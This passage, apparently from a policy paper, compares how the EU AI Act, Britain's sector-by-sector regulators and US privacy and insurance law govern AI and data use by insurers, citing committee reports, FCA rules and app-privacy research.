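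The clearest conflict was between the AI Act and European data protection law, both of which cover every industry. A company checking whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group may need data on ethnicity, which data protection law tightly restricts. The amendments widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). New York's insurance department avoided the problem by not requiring insurers to collect the data. Replacing sectoral rules with horizontal ones can therefore shift a conflict to the horizontal laws instead of resolving it.

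Orrick also lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes. The Commission had proposed making the office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would help when one company makes both the model and the tool, but in insurance a separate software company often makes the tool.

The EU's experience shows that legislators can impose duties on developers centrally, leave insurance supervisors in charge of insurers, and let those supervisors get information from developers. Congress could copy that design but could not expect the same legal effect, because EU law prevails over conflicting national law in insurance as in everything else, and no member state has anything like section 1012(b) to invoke.

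Many European countries used to let insurers charge men and women different premiums for car and life insurance, under an exception in an EU equality directive. The Court of Justice struck down the exception in *Test-Achats* (2011), and insurers across the EU had until December 2012 to stop using sex to set new customers' premiums. In *Ojo*, by contrast, Texas's permissive insurance code defeated a federal civil rights claim. An American law with the AI Act's two layers could meet the same obstacle in insurance pricing unless it mentioned insurance. The European record also doesn't cover the opposite situation, in which a strict state rule needs protection from a general federal ban.

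The Act may still help American regulators indirectly. It applies to any firm that places AI on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. An American vendor that sells a life insurance model in Europe will have to prepare documentation that a state commissioner could ask to see.

### Britain's choice of existing regulators

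In a March 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI under their existing powers (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision). It decided against an AI statute and a new AI regulator. Its February 2024 consultation response kept this approach but accepted that binding measures would eventually be necessary, PoliticsHome reported. The approach has outlasted a change of government. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that rules already apply to AI "at the point of use," according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

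Sector-by-sector regulation works best where a strong regulator exists, and some areas lack one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in 2023 that no regulator in Britain has general responsibility for recruitment and employment. A job applicant rejected by software would have to rely on equality and data protection law.

In insurance, by contrast, neither British regulator has written a rulebook for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how insurers treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises their finances. Since 2023 the FCA has required firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, whatever technology they use. Named senior managers are also personally accountable for their part of the business.

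One FCA rule shows that a regulator can effectively control an algorithm without mentioning it. Home and car insurers used to raise prices year by year for customers who were unlikely to leave, and their models became good at identifying them. The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paying high margins in 2018 would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average price for their risk. Since January 2022, an insurer may not quote a renewing customer a higher price than it would offer an equivalent new one. The FCA did not need to understand the models, because the harm was visible in the prices. The same method would be hard to apply to a claims summary that leaves out a doctor's letter, because the omission would not show up in a price.

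British insurers use AI more than any other financial firms. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 95 percent of insurers that responded used it, compared with 75 percent of all firms. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses that firms reported, and 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The Prudential Regulation Authority supervises both banks and insurers, yet its main principles on managing model risk, in force since 2024, apply to banks but not insurers.

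### What Parliament found

The House of Commons Treasury Committee spent a year examining AI in finance and received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). In January 2026 it concluded that the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see approach" and "not doing enough," as quoted in *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks* (Sagar, 2026). It wanted the regulators to run stress tests for AI-driven market shocks. It also wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer rules apply to AI and how much senior managers must understand, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*.

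Most of the harms in the report are possible ones, such as decisions that nobody can explain and prices that exclude disadvantaged customers. The report shows that regulators had not checked for these harms, but not that customers had suffered them. SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) summarizes the list, which includes one true gap in regulation. People ask ChatGPT and similar tools for financial advice, but the FCA supervises firms that it has authorized to give such advice, and these do not usually include the makers of general chatbots.

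The committee also criticized the slow use of a power that American regulators would like to have. Since January 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system, which puts the supplier's services to financial firms under the direct oversight of the Bank and the FCA. A year later, it had not designated any. Because the power is meant to protect financial stability, a designated laboratory would not have to show that its model treats claimants fairly. The power would still let a regulator see when many insurers depend on one supplier.

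Progress since then has been modest. In May 2026 the FCA began collecting examples of good and poor practice and joined the Bank and the Treasury in a statement on powerful models and cyber resilience, according to Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026). Regulators also faced pressure in the other direction. Eight days after the Treasury Committee accused them of doing too little, two cabinet ministers wrote to them about supporting growth through AI (Kendall and Kyle, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, 2026).

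### Plans for powerful models

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also examined the companies that make the models. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, found that Britain has no legislative framework for the most advanced AI. The AI Security Institute tests new models before release, but only with the laboratories' agreement. The committee warned that this voluntary arrangement does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps, including no power to stop a release, no compulsory incident reporting, and no protection for whistleblowers. Almost none of the gaps is specific to one industry, so a larger budget for the FCA or any other sector regulator would not close them.

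The British government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in July 2024 but has not introduced a bill. In January 2026 a minister declined in the Lords to speculate about one and said that a consultation would come first, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. The closest thing to a law is now a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services. In October the AI minister, Narayan, said the government was considering how to use the bill to get near misses reported and to guard against AI systems acting outside human control (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government tabled the amendment a week later, leaving the details to later regulations and a consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

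In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could be covered by the law as a critical supplier. How far the power extends will depend on the regulations. The British government, which is committed to regulating by sector, is trying to reach developers through the sectors that buy from them, much as the NAIC tried to do with its vendor registry. Parliament had not finished with the bill in early December, and the Lords were due to consider it again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

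The government does not intend to go much further. On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on advanced AI and said compulsory independent testing would be counterproductive (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He feared that Britain would lose access to models made elsewhere. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

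Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. This supports Reynolds only in part. Britain has had delays without any law on advanced models, so something else must have caused them. The EU, which has such a law, is only 4 percentage points higher.

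Britain is a useful comparison for American insurance because it has one conduct regulator for insurers and one legislature with power over them, so its gaps cannot come from differences among states. If a chatbot gives unregulated financial advice in London, or nobody can compel an AI laboratory to explain a model update, the cause is that Britain divides regulation by industry. The United States would have the same problem even if all fifty state insurance codes were identical, so neither uniform state laws nor a federal ban on state laws would fix it.

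Parliament can override the FCA's rules with any later statute, without mentioning insurance, so the British case cannot show what a reservation like McCarran-Ferguson does. Reynolds's fear of losing access applies poorly to Congress, since most leading laboratories are American. It is more relevant to a small state that wants to make laboratories register before insurers may use their models.

### Health data outside HIPAA

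The United States has a longer record of sector-by-sector rules in privacy law. Congress passed a statute for credit reports in 1970, another for school records in 1974, and one for video rentals in 1988, after a newspaper published a list of films the Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented. HIPAA followed for health care in 1996. Each statute covers only certain holders of information, so the same fact can be protected in one place and not in another. HIPAA covers a note about depression in a psychiatrist's file, but usually not in an app the patient downloaded.

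Huckvale, Torous and Larsen (2019) measured what happens in that gap in *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps for Depression and Smoking Cessation*. They intercepted the internet traffic of 36 leading apps in the United States and Australia and found 33 sending data to outside companies, including 29 sending it to Google or Facebook for advertising or analysis. Only 12 of the 28 apps that sent data to Google disclosed it, and 11 of the 36 had no privacy policy. The sample was small, and much of the traffic identified a phone rather than a named person. But advertisers can often link a phone to its owner, and a person's use of a depression app is sensitive information.

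Closing the gap has taken decades. In 2009 Congress required companies that keep personal health records outside HIPAA to notify people of breaches, and assigned enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC brought its first case under that rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a drug discount service that it accused of passing users' prescription and health information to Facebook, Google and others. GoodRx admitted no wrongdoing and paid $1.5 million. The same year, Washington State passed a law that requires companies outside HIPAA to get consent before they collect or share health data beyond what a service needs, and lets consumers sue. Most other states still have no comparable statute.

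The FTC could act against GoodRx because its authority over deceptive practices covers most industries. In 1945, Congress removed that authority over insurance wherever a state regulates it, so a gap in a state's insurance rules is more likely to remain until the state closes it.

On the other hand, insurance law has an advantage over HIPAA because it applies to the insurer's decision, whoever holds the data. Suppose a data broker buys information from a depression app and sells it on. HIPAA applies to neither company, but if a life insurer in Colorado uses the information in a pricing model, the state's insurance rules on outside data apply. A lender in a state with no general AI law could buy the same information and would be subject only to older credit and civil rights laws.
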